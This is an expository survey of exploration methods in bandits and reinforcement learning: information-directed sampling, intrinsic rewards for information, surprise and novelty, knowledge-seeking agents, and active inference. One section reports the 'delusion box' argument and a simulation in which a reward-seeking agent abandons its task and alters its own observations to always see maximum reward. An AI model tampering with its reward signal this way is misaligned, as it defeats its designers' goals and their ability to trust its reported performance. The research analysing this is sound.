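Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling to give credit to such actions. The agent estimates two quantities for each action *a*. The expected regret Δ(*a*) is how much less the action is expected to pay than the truly best action. The information gain *g*(*a*) is the expected information gain about which action is best. The agent then chooses a set of probabilities π for its actions that minimises the information ratio

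$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where Δ(π) and *g*(π) are averages over the actions, weighted by those probabilities.

In the running example, the better of the two arms has an expected payout of 0.68. The expected regret is therefore 0.08 for the familiar arm and 0.18 for the new one. A pull of the new arm provides 0.18 bits about which arm is better, and a pull of the familiar arm provides none. If the agent tries the new arm with probability *x*, the ratio is

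$$\frac{(0.08 + 0.1x)^2}{0.18x}$$

which is lowest at *x* = 0.8. The number of bits makes no difference to the answer here, because only one arm provides any. The result is simply 0.08/0.1, the one-pull value of perfect information divided by the immediate loss from exploring. After one failure, *x* falls to 0.08, so the agent usually pulls the familiar arm but will eventually try the other again.

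Without randomness, an agent that chose the familiar arm once would pull it forever, because the pull doesn't change its belief and the same belief always leads to the same choice. Russo and Van Roy show that the agent never needs to randomise between more than two actions, which makes the calculation manageable.

The ratio also limits total regret. If it never exceeds λ, the expected regret on each pull is at most the square root of λ times the information gained on that pull. The total information gained can't exceed the entropy *H* of the agent's initial belief about which action is best. It follows that the expected regret over *T* pulls is at most

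$$\sqrt{\lambda H T}$$

With *K* actions and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is at most *K*/2. For ten arms that are equally likely to be best and 1,000 pulls, this limits expected regret to 107. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, average regret was 18.0 for information-directed sampling, 22.8 for the Bayesian confidence bound, 28.1 for Thompson sampling, 51.0 for the knowledge gradient and 130.7 for UCB1. These are old results on a simple problem, but they show that a rule with a proven guarantee, such as UCB1, may still explore far too much.

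### The same arm with few pulls left

The table shows what each rule does with the untried arm when the familiar arm has a score of 0.6. The last two columns give the probability that the agent chooses the untried arm.

| Pulls left | Optimal choice | Score with perfect information | Score with knowledge gradient | Information-directed sampling | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 40% |
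| 2 | Familiar | 0.58 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | Familiar | 0.66 | 0.57 | 80% | 40% |
| 4 | New | 0.74 | 0.60 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | New | 0.82 | 0.63 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | New | 8.42 | 3.80 | 80% | 40% |

The first two rules take account of the number of pulls left and are wrong only near the point where the optimal choice changes. Information-directed sampling and Thompson sampling depend only on the current belief, so on the last pull, when learning is useless, they lose 0.08 and 0.04 on average. BEB with β = 1 always tries the new arm and loses 0.1. Its plan assumes no learning, so the number of pulls left multiplies both arms' scores equally and the choice never changes.

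This fault matters little over 1,000 pulls but a great deal over three. Russo and Van Roy intended their rule for long problems, in which the optimal choice for a given belief hardly changes from one pull to the next until near the end. They suggest designers could make the rule explore less as time runs out, but leave this to later work.

Discounting is one way to include the future. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) gives a version for agents with a discount factor γ and adds a parameter α that sets the balance between regret and information. Its limit on total regret is

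$$\left(\frac{\Psi_\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)^{\alpha} H^{\,1-\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the information term disappears and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With α = 1/2, the limit has the same form as Russo and Van Roy's, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the number of pulls. Its measure of information also depends on γ and becomes the ordinary information gain as γ approaches 1.

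### Choosing what to learn about

The ratio includes only information about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy compare this with a rule that scores each action by its expected reward plus λ times the information gained about everything unknown. In their example, a shop can show a customer any selection of *n* products. The customer picks a favourite from these, and the shop's reward is 1 if it is their first choice overall, 1/2 if it is their second, 1/3 if it is their third and so on. The shop should always show all *n* products, so it has nothing to learn about which selection is best.

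After the customer has picked a favourite, a shop that values all information instead hides that product to find out the second choice, then hides both to find out the third. With ten products and λ = 1 (in nats), it makes seven poor offers in a row and loses 5.3 in total before it goes back to showing everything. Information-directed sampling makes no poor offers here, because the best action is already certain. For the same reason, it assigns no value to information about the coin under the cup.

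Two newer methods extend this choice of what to measure. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) applies the ratio to an agent that sees some context before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's record before choosing a treatment. The agent measures the information it would gain about the best rule for choosing an action in each context, and recalculates the ratio for each new context. As in the original method, it randomises between at most two actions.

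*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) concerns agents that learn from people's judgements of their behaviour. Learning every detail of a large environment would take too long, so the agent tries to learn only a simplified version that is accurate to within a tolerance ε. The proof for an approximate form of the method uses an auxiliary reward that includes an information bonus:

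$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,E\big[\text{KL}\big]$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the simplified environment's predictions and the agent's current average prediction. The approximate algorithm itself uses a different reward, but under any policy the expected totals of the two rewards differ by only a limited amount. The agent can gain at most log *K*(ε) nats about the simplified environment, where *K*(ε) depends on the tolerance. Over *T* episodes of *H* steps each, the regret is at most of the order of

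$$\sqrt{H^3\,T\log K(\epsilon)}$$

Four times as many episodes therefore only double the limit, so the limit on average regret per episode halves. The theorem also sets λ in proportion to the square root of *T*, which makes information more valuable in a longer run. But λ stays the same throughout the run, even as the last episode approaches.

These limits hold on average over the agent's prior. *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025) proves that the information ratio can also give a limit on regret in a single unknown world, without a prior. This matters to a designer who has no good reason to trust any particular prior.

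### Information that pays only in combination

Suppose the new arm has failed once, so its expected payout is 0.333. Even if it pays next time, its expected payout rises only to 0.5, still below 0.6. The knowledge gradient is therefore zero, and the agent never tries the arm again, even with 100 pulls left.

The agent would do better to try the arm up to three more times, stopping at the first failure and staying with the arm if all three pulls succeed. These trials lower expected reward by 0.3. There is a 10 per cent chance that all three succeed, in which case the arm is worth 0.067 more than the familiar one on each of the remaining 97 pulls. The plan's expected gain is 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35. A modified rule called KG\*, which evaluates several pulls of the same arm at once, can find gains of this kind.

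KG\* doesn't help when the useful combination involves different actions. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a prize is in one of 64 places, and the agent can test one place or a whole group. It also has a safe option worth half as much as the prize. Testing half the remaining places each time would find the prize in six tests. But the first test of 32 places can't locate the prize, so its knowledge gradient is zero. A test of one place might find the prize at once, so the agent tests places one at a time and needs about 32 tests on average. Information-directed sampling uses the faster method because each halving provides one bit, even though the first five bits don't make any place a better choice than the safe option.

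Information-directed sampling also fails on the example of the two folded slips of paper. The first slip on its own provides 0 bits about the prize, so its knowledge gradient and its information gain about the best action are both zero. If no action provides information, the algorithm in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* takes the action with the lowest expected regret. An agent choosing between the first slip and the safe exit would therefore take the exit and get 0.6, although it would get 0.98 by unfolding both slips.

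Looking further ahead solves this problem but takes more computation. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* describes a method that simulates several steps into the future and uses the agent's current beliefs to choose which actions to simulate. Its deeper search led to better choices than using the one-step value of perfect information.

Rewarding the agent for information about everything would also get it to unfold the first slip, but would give it just as much reason to lift the cup.

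## Rewards for information, surprise and novelty

When a designer rewards an agent for learning, whether or not what it learns is useful, the agent's behaviour depends on how the designer measures knowledge. Some common measures lead the agent to watch random noise for as long as it can.

### Scores that reward every change of belief

Let Ψ(*p*) be a score for the belief *p*. If the reward for an observation is the rise in this score, the expected reward is

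$$\sum_o P(o)\,\Psi(p_o) - \Psi(p)$$

The value of information has this form, with *V* as the score. Jensen's inequality again shows that the expected reward is never negative when the score is convex. If the score is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches like those of *V*, the expected reward is positive for every observation that might change the belief.

Negative entropy is a strictly convex score, and if it is used, the expected reward is the expected information gain. The sum of the squared probabilities is also strictly convex, and its reward is the Brier gain, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed a squared-error score for weather forecasts in 1950. The table compares the two gains with the value of information for an agent that can take the safe exit.

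| Observation | Information gain (bits) | Brier gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, *q* = 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sign, *q* = 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Bell | 0.311 | 0.167 | 0.15 |
| Perfect sign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both gains are positive for the weak sign, even though it has no value for choosing a door. But they rank the bell and the sign with *q* = 0.8 differently, so a designer who wants to reward information still has to choose a score. Strictly convex scores are guaranteed to rank two observations the same way only when one is a garbled version of the other.

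Each reward is a rise in the same score, so the rewards for a series of observations add up to the score of the last belief minus the score of the first. Without discounting, an agent can't increase its total reward by receiving the same information in smaller portions.

### Accuracy as an end in itself

Philosophers reached the same mathematics by asking whether it is rational to want evidence for its own sake. In epistemic utility theory, a belief has a worth that depends only on how close it is to the truth, so accuracy is a final value. Graham Oddie, in *Conditionalization, Cogency, and Cognitive Value* (1997), and Wayne Myrvold, in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning* (2012), both argue that someone with this value should expect to gain from free evidence. (Myrvold's title uses "epistemic value" in the philosophers' sense.)

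Let *S(b, s)* be the accuracy of the belief *b* when the true state is *s*. By the lights of someone who believes *p*, the best expected accuracy is

$$G(p) = \max_b \sum_s p(s)\,S(b,s)$$

This is the formula for *V* with beliefs in place of actions, so Good's theorem applies to the choice of what to believe. If an agent always expects its own belief, whatever it is, to be more accurate than any other, *G* is strictly convex, and any evidence that might change the belief has a positive expected value.

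Suppose we measure accuracy as minus the squared distance between a belief and the truth. A belief that gives the doors even odds has an accuracy of −0.5. When *q* = 0.8, looking at the sign raises the expected accuracy to −0.32. This increase of 0.18 is the Brier gain in the table.

Some measures of closeness don't work. If accuracy were minus the plain distance between the truth and the probability of the left door, someone with a probability of 0.8 would expect an accuracy of −0.32 from keeping it and −0.2 from raising it to 1. They would therefore expect to be more accurate if they became certain without any evidence.

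The theory doesn't specify which truths matter, so someone who cares more about the prize than about the coin under the cup has to weight the two questions differently.

### Information, prediction error, novelty and control

To calculate information gain exactly, an agent must maintain a belief about every hypothesis it has about the world, which takes a lot of computation. Designers have therefore rewarded several other quantities, which can differ from information gain.

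Prediction error, or surprise, is the nearest to information gain. Aubret and colleagues derive it from information gain by leaving out a term. The information in an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the true model of the world gives it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave it. The agent doesn't have the true model, but if the designer assumes that the world is deterministic, the first term is zero and only the agent's surprise remains. With a further assumption about how the errors are distributed, surprise becomes the squared distance between the predicted and the observed state.

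Novelty rewards depend on how often the agent has seen something. Counting is easy in a small world, but two camera images are almost never identical, so in a large one every count would stay near zero. Marc Bellemare and colleagues therefore introduced pseudo-counts in 2016. A model gives each observation a probability ρ before the agent sees it and a higher probability ρ′ immediately afterwards, and the pseudo-count is

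$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

An observation counts as familiar if seeing it once more hardly changes its probability. The reward is proportional to 1/√*N̂*, much like the bonuses for rarely tried actions, but here the agent maximises it in its own right.

Empowerment measures an agent's control as the largest mutual information it could create between its next few actions and what it will then observe. A light switch that is known to work provides one bit of empowerment every time, because the agent can choose between light and dark, even though it has nothing left to learn about the switch.

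### Attraction to noise

Knowledge-seeking agents are idealised agents whose only goal is to learn as much as possible. Early versions sought surprise, which fails as a goal when the world is random. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, 2013) introduced a version that seeks information gain instead.

Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis ν about its environment a weight *w*(ν). Its prediction ξ is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, and its expected surprise is the entropy of ξ, which has two parts:

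$$H(\xi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,D(\nu\,\|\,\xi) \;+\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first part is the expected information gain about which hypothesis is true. The second is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the truth. In a deterministic world the second part is zero, so the two kinds of agent have the same goal.

To see the difference at the doors, suppose that someone tosses the coin again each time the agent puts the cup back, and that each reading of the sign has an independent chance of being wrong.

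| Observation | Expected surprise (bits) | Information about the prize | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign with *q* = 0.8, first reading | 1 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| The same sign, second reading | 0.904 | 0.182 | 0.722 |
| A new toss of the coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises surprise is at first indifferent between the sign and the coin. After reading the sign once, it prefers the coin and never has a reason to return to the sign.

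In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested such agents in a simulated maze on a 10-by-10 grid. A square next to the starting point showed random signals, drawn from so many possibilities that each was very improbable. Two agents that sought improbable observations stayed there and stopped exploring. The agent that sought information gain ignored the noise, because watching it did not change the agent's beliefs about the maze.

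The difference also appeared in a second test without a trap, where the only random thing in the maze was a dispenser that gave a reward three times out of four. The agents had to learn the layout as they went. After 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, the information-seeking agent had visited 98.8 per cent of the squares it could reach, and the two surprise-seeking agents 86.9 and 72.7 per cent. When Aslanides told the agents the layout and left them to find one dispenser, the figures fell to 77.2, 66.2 and 65.9 per cent. In that case, finding the dispenser left nothing more to learn. The information-seeking agent then moved at random, since no action was better than any other, while the surprise-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser to watch it.

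The experiments are small and use approximate planning. The surprise-seeking agents collected more reward at the dispenser than an agent that was trying to maximise reward. In theory this shouldn't happen on average, and Aslanides could not explain it, which is a reason to be cautious about the results.

Resistance to noise also depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. If its hypotheses are about the coin's bias, and it already knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing from a new toss. If each hypothesis instead specifies the outcome of every future toss, each toss rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, and the agent earns one bit of reward.

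### Information-seeking as a supplement to reward

An agent that seeks information learns things that a reward-seeking agent may never find out. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain that a Bayesian agent with a very broad prior eventually learns how well its own policy does, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently. The information-seeking agent learns to predict that too.

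Lattimore's BayesExp combines the two. It normally maximises reward, but whenever the information it could gain over the next stretch of time exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it seeks only information for that stretch. BayesExp avoids the permanent mistakes that a discounting agent using a Gittins index can make. Leike and Hutter report that, with a suitable discount function, its average shortfall from the best possible policy tends to zero in every computable environment.

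That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent at each moment with the best policy from its current situation. If the world contains traps that no agent can leave, an agent in a trap does as well as any other could from there. Aslanides adds that in an uncertain world with traps, only an agent reckless enough to eventually fall into them can meet the standard.

In large environments, designers have had to approximate. VIME, published by Rein Houthooft and colleagues in 2016, used neural networks with uncertain weights and rewarded the change in those weights after each observation. Aubret and colleagues note that it was tested only in simple environments and that computing the reward can take a lot of processing. Other programs reward disagreement among several models. This avoids the noise problem because the disagreement shrinks as the models learn, but the designer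 has to train all of them. A third approach rewards improvement in prediction, so an agent gets nothing for watching a fair coin, because its predictions never get better.

Random network distillation, published by Yuri Burda and colleagues in 2018, measures novelty. The agent trains one network to reproduce the output of another, which has fixed random weights. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar. The target output depends only on the observation, so the trained network doesn't have to predict anything random. An agent using this method scored higher than the average human player on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. A screen that kept showing new random pictures could still keep the agent watching, because each picture would be unfamiliar.

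### Why an agent that wants information has no use for false observations

An agent might also get reward by tampering with its own senses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations of the world in any way it chooses. They argue that an agent that maximises an observed reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations would produce that pattern, and one whose goal is to predict correctly would make its observations trivially predictable.

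Aslanides built a simple case of the first kind. A reward-seeking agent that could plan six steps ahead searched for the dispenser until it came within six steps of a square that would alter its observations. It then gave up the search and went straight to that square, and every observation afterward showed the maximum reward.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason to use the box. If it sets the box so that the sign always appears to point left, it knows what it will see and learns nothing about the prize. No other setting helps either, because the box's output is a function of the true observation. The output can't contain more information about the world than that observation, and it usually contains less.

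The argument works for information gain but not for surprise, since an agent that seeks surprise would choose a box that adds random noise. It also covers only false observations, not an agent that could erase its memory and learn everything again. If the reward is the fall in entropy, such an agent loses exactly as much by forgetting as it gains by relearning. If the reward is the distance its beliefs move, and the designer counts only movements that follow an observation, the agent can earn the reward repeatedly.

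### What the best policy for each reward would learn

When an agent explores badly in an experiment, it is hard to tell whether its reward was wrong or it failed to maximise that reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separate the two in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an October preprint, by studying which policies are exactly optimal for each reward and what an agent would learn by following them. The results don't show that any learning program would find those policies.

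Their criterion compares policies by whether experience from one can be used to imitate experience from another. As with garbled signals, someone who has read a perfect sign can imitate a less accurate one by adding noise, but not the other way round. Anyone can imitate tosses of a fair coin by tossing another one, so the criterion gives no credit for watching noise.

To make this exact, let *E(Q)* be the distribution of the agent's recorded history if the true world is *Q*, and let *T(Q)* be the distribution of the history to be imitated. *G* is a rule, possibly randomised, for turning one history into another. The error of the best rule in its worst world is

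$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G\,\sup_Q\; d_{\text{TV}}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big)$$

where *d*<sub>TV</sub> is the total variation distance. The rule may not depend on which world is the true one. A policy explores at least as well as another if, for any fixed length of the other's history, this error falls to zero as the first agent collects more experience. If the reverse fails, the first policy strictly dominates the second.

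The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent has to choose between two modes at the start and can't switch later. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

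Inspection strictly dominates play because an agent that has inspected can simulate the display's output from the known rule and copy the alarm from its own record, while an agent that has played can't recover the answer it missed. Any finite silence is compatible with both a later alarm and no alarm, and in the worst world the agent's best guess is wrong half the time.

Yet several rewards make play optimal:

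- An agent that maximises surprise plays, whatever its discount factor. The colours earn it one bit every time the display changes. Not knowing the answer also makes the alarm itself more surprising: the first chance for it to ring is worth 0.81 bits on average to an agent that played and 0.5 to one that inspected.
- An agent with a pseudo-count reward plays if it adds up its reward over 64 steps or more. Over 1,000 steps it can earn at least 85.3 by playing and at most 65.3 by inspecting, because the blank display keeps producing the same observation.
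- An agent that maximises empowerment plays in order to keep control of the digits. This earns it half a bit per step on average, and it would earn nothing in the long run after inspecting.

Rewards for changes of belief do better here. Viteri and colleagues test information gain, Brier gain and two measures of how far a belief has moved. The absolute measure sums the absolute changes in the probabilities, and the Hellinger measure sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. All four rewards make inspection optimal with any discount factor below 1.

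The preprint also has a result on compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its past. In the setup, one of two buttons reveals an unknown fact about the world and the other shows a random bit, and each button then repeats its first answer forever. The recorded histories look alike, so a compressor with no information about which button is which scores them the same in both possible arrangements. In one of those arrangements, some optimal policy presses the useless button. As with the repeated coin tosses, the record alone doesn't determine which observations are information and which are noise.

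### Three bits in stages or four at once

The two measures of movement fail in a different example, with sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only three, one at a time. The table gives the undiscounted totals.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
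| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.875 | 3 |

An agent that maximises either kind of movement chooses to learn less. Under the absolute measure, learning a bit rules out half of the remaining worlds, which takes a total probability of one half from them and adds it to the others, for a reward of 1. Learning everything at once takes 15/16 from the false worlds and adds it to the true one, for a reward of 1.875. No single update can earn more than 2, but a series of updates can. Information gain and Brier gain are increases in a fixed score, so their totals depend only on the first and last beliefs.

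Viteri and colleagues prove that agents with a discount factor of 0.9 or higher prefer stages under both measures. Solving for the exact thresholds gives about 0.56 for absolute movement and 0.85 for Hellinger movement. Agents with discount factors below these thresholds take the four bits.

### Finitely and infinitely many worlds

Suppose that there are finitely many possible worlds, that the agent gives each one a positive probability, and that its score is continuous and strictly convex. Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy strictly dominates another, it has a higher expected total reward. If some policy dominates every other, the optimal policies are exactly those that dominate every other.

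The proof shows that if one history can imitate another and has almost the same expected score, the second can imitate the first with a small average error. If every world has a probability of at least *a*, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/*a* in each world. The score must be strictly convex. For example, the value of information at the doors, which is not strictly convex, is the same with the sign at *q* = 0.6 as with no sign, even though reading the sign strictly dominates not reading it.

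The theorem applies to totals without discounting. With γ = 0.9, an information-seeking agent that must choose between one bit now and two bits ten steps later will take the one bit. The two later bits are worth only 0.70 after discounting, so the agent chooses the option that teaches it less.

With infinitely many worlds, the guarantee can fail. In the example, the alarm never rings with probability one half, and the remaining probability is spread over all possible delays, halving with each additional step. An agent that only waits eventually hears the alarm or becomes almost sure that it will never ring. Every policy therefore has an undiscounted information gain of 2 bits and a Brier gain of 2/3, so both rewards rank inspection and play equally, although inspection strictly dominates.

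How serious this is depends on whether one accepts the worst-case standard. If the alarm has had ten chances to ring and stayed silent, the probability that it will still ring is only about one in a thousand. An agent that trusts its prior has lost very little by not inspecting, and the large error remains only in worlds it considers extremely unlikely. For average errors, Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain detects every strict improvement, provided the total is finite. A designer who doubts the agent's prior has more reason to care about the worst case.

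They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, by adding up the errors in imitating a long list of other histories. It rewards every strict improvement, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Even a perfect score can't guarantee complete exploration. For example, if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, every policy leaves at least one bit unread.

Viteri and colleagues disclose that AI systems contributed to the preprint's proofs and code, but the figures for the alarm and the four bits are simple enough to check by hand. The evidence that the new kind of score helps in practice is weaker. In a planning study with 22 small sets of worlds, policies that minimised the average imitation error over three steps did better than Brier gain on a harder four-step test in 18 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. However, the comparison was designed after the results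 were known, and in an earlier benchmark the new score never beat Brier gain.

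## The epistemic term in active inference

The agents in the last section sought information because a designer rewarded them for it. Proponents of active inference claim that their agents need no such added reward, because the incentive to learn comes from the same principle that governs perception. Critics dispute that the incentive follows from this principle. Even if it does, the incentive may not match what the information is worth to the agent.

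### Free energy in perception and in planning

Active inference grew out of the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a single account of how brains perceive and act. Suppose that an agent observes *o* and holds an approximate belief *Q(s)* about the state. If *P(o, s)* is its model of how states and observations go together, its variational free energy is

$$F = E_Q[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)] = \text{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)] - \ln P(o)$$

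The divergence is zero when *Q* is the exact Bayesian belief and positive otherwise, so an agent that lowers *F* by adjusting *Q* comes closer to Bayes' rule. Rearranging the terms gives

$$F = \text{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] - E_Q[\ln P(o \mid s)]$$

In this version, the divergence is called complexity and measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The other term, accuracy, measures how well the belief explains the observation.

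For example, suppose the sign with *q* = 0.8 points left. An agent that keeps its belief at even odds has a free energy of 0.916 nats. Raising the probability of the left door to 0.8 adds 0.193 nats of complexity but improves accuracy from −0.916 to −0.500. The free energy falls to its lowest possible value, −ln *P(o)* = 0.693.

When the agent plans, the observations haven't arrived yet, and it also needs goals. Active inference represents goals as a preference distribution *P̃*, which gives desired observations a high probability. The expected free energy of an action *a* is

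$$G(a) = E_{Q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

and the agent prefers actions with a low *G*. For a plan with several actions, the standard scheme adds up *G* over the steps.

### Two ways to split expected free energy

To separate goals from information, we write *P̃(o, s)* as *P̃(o)* times the probability of the state given the observation, and use the agent's own future belief *Q(s | o, a)* for the latter. Then

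$$G(a) = -\underbrace{E[\ln \tilde P(o)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{E\big[\text{KL}[Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

The epistemic value is the expected information gain about the state.

By Bayes' rule, *Q(s | o, a)*/*Q(s | a)* equals *P(o | s)*/*Q(o | a)*. The epistemic value is therefore the entropy of the predicted observations minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Substituting this into *G* gives the other common form:

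$$G(a) = \underbrace{\text{KL}[Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the mismatch between what the agent expects to observe and what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is high when the observation would be hard to predict even if the agent knew the state.

The name "expected free energy" covers more than one quantity. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines risk over states instead of observations. The chain rule for divergences shows that this version is larger by the average divergence between the agent's future belief about the state and the belief that its preferences would imply. More generally, Wei proves that the negative sum of pragmatic and epistemic value is only a lower bound on *G* as first defined, because the agent's future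 belief may differ from the conditional distribution in *P̃*.

As with the knowledge-seeking agents, whether the epistemic term assigns value to watching noise depends on the agent's hypotheses. If the agent's model treats the result of a coin toss as noise in the observation rather than as part of the state, the entropy of the result equals the ambiguity. The two cancel out, so watching the toss has no epistemic value.

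### A maze with a cue

Friston and colleagues illustrated expected free energy in 2015 with a T-shaped maze. An animal starts at the junction and doesn't know which of the two upper arms contains a reward. A cue in the lower arm shows which one. The animal has two moves, and it can't leave an upper arm once it enters.

Suppose that the better arm gives a good outcome on 90 per cent of steps and a bad one on the rest, and that the other arm has these rates reversed. A good outcome is worth 2, a bad one −2 and anything else 0. These values are the log preferences up to a constant, which is the same for every plan and is left out of the table. Seeing the cue provides 0.693 nats of information about which arm is better, while one step in an upper arm provides 0.368.

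| Plan | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy | Expected reward if the agent can use the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, then stay there | 0 | 1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |
| Cue, then an upper arm | 0 | 1.061 | −1.061 | 1.6 |
| An upper arm, then stay there | 0 | 0.736 | −0.736 | 0 |
| Junction, then an upper arm | 0 | 0.368 | −0.368 | 0 |

Without the epistemic term, all the plans would score equally, because the standard scheme is open-loop. It evaluates "cue, then left arm" as though the agent would go left whatever the cue showed. The epistemic term breaks the tie in favour of the cue. Once the agent has seen the cue, it plans again with its new belief, and the arm the cue indicated now has a pragmatic value of 1.6.

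The agent gets the right answer because the plan with the lowest expected free energy is, oddly, to look at the cue twice. The calculation counts the second look as much as the first because it measures each step's information gain against a belief that it never updates during the plan.

A small change in the payoffs makes the method choose a worse plan. If a bad outcome is worth −1 instead of −2, entering an upper arm at once and staying has a pragmatic value of 1 and an expected free energy of −1.736. The lowest expected free energy of any plan that starts with the cue is −1.561. An agent that minimizes expected free energy therefore ignores the cue and expects a reward of 1, while a Bayes-optimal agent would look at the cue first and expect 1.7.

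### Whether the term follows from the theory

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the premise that agents minimise variational free energy. Their actions can affect only future free energy, and the future is uncertain, so they must minimise the free energy that they expect. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that *G* isn't the expected value of variational free energy. They define a more direct extension, the free energy of the future:

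$$F_{\text{future}}(a) = E_{Q(o,s \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o,a) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

The only difference from *G* is that the belief in the first term is the one the agent will hold after the observation, as it is in *F*. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G(a) = F_{\text{future}}(a) - \text{expected information gain}$$

so the incentive to explore comes entirely from the difference between the two quantities. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration.

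The complexity term explains why. In perception, the observation has already arrived, and the complexity penalty stops the belief from moving further than the evidence warrants. In planning, an agent can also reduce the penalty by avoiding evidence. If we split the preference model into a likelihood and the predicted states, the average complexity equals the expected information gain, so the agent is penalized for expecting to learn. If we instead split it as in the derivation of pragmatic and epistemic value, the information terms cancel and only pragmatic value remains. The agent has no incentive to explore under either split.

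They propose instead that the agent minimise the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future it predicts and the one it desires. This objective keeps an epistemic term and has a clear interpretation, but with exact inference and the same preference model as before, it reduces to the risk term alone. Without the ambiguity term, the agent is again drawn to noise. An agent with no preference about what a screen shows would favour a fresh random bit over a blank screen by 0.693 nats, even if the bit is observation noise in its model.

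Another defence starts from physics. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) argues that an organism's most likely path minimises expected free energy if the organism is described coarsely enough for its own motion, though not necessarily that of its surroundings, to follow classical mechanics. According to Wei, derivations of this kind assume a "precise agent", meaning that future actions and observations have matching entropy, and it remains open whether real environments satisfy this assumption. Even if they do, a result about how organisms probably behave doesn't show that a designer should build agents to behave the same way.

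### Planning as variational inference

Researchers have recently studied whether an agent can find plans with low expected free energy using the same kind of inference it uses for perception. Planning as inference treats the plan as an unknown. The agent infers which actions it most probably took, "given that my goals were achieved", as Millidge and colleagues put it.

Taken literally, this question leads to an error that researchers call optimistic inference. If the animal in the maze assumes it found the reward, it will infer that whichever arm it chose was the better one, and the cue will seem unnecessary. In 2024, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that stops the agent from planning as though it could control chance. The corrected method maximises expected reward but still has no separate term for information.

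Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add that term through the agent's model. They multiply the model by a preference distribution and by three "epistemic priors". One favours plans that leave the future state open. Another favours states that produce predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would teach the agent about its model's parameters. If *q(u)* is the agent's distribution over plans, the variational free energy of the enlarged model is

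$$F[q] = E_{q(u)}[G(u)] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant}$$

where *G* now also includes a reward for learning the parameters, which they call novelty. The best distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-P(u) - G(u) - C(u)\big)$$

where *P(u)* is the cost that the prior assigns to the plan and *C(u)* is its complexity.

This proves that variational inference can produce planning by expected free energy. It doesn't fully answer Millidge and colleagues' objection, because the incentive to learn enters through the epistemic priors, which were chosen to produce it. These priors are also unusual because each depends on the distribution *q* that the agent is trying to find. An earlier version with the same title, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), called the result the "Expected Free Energy theorem" but used the same priors.

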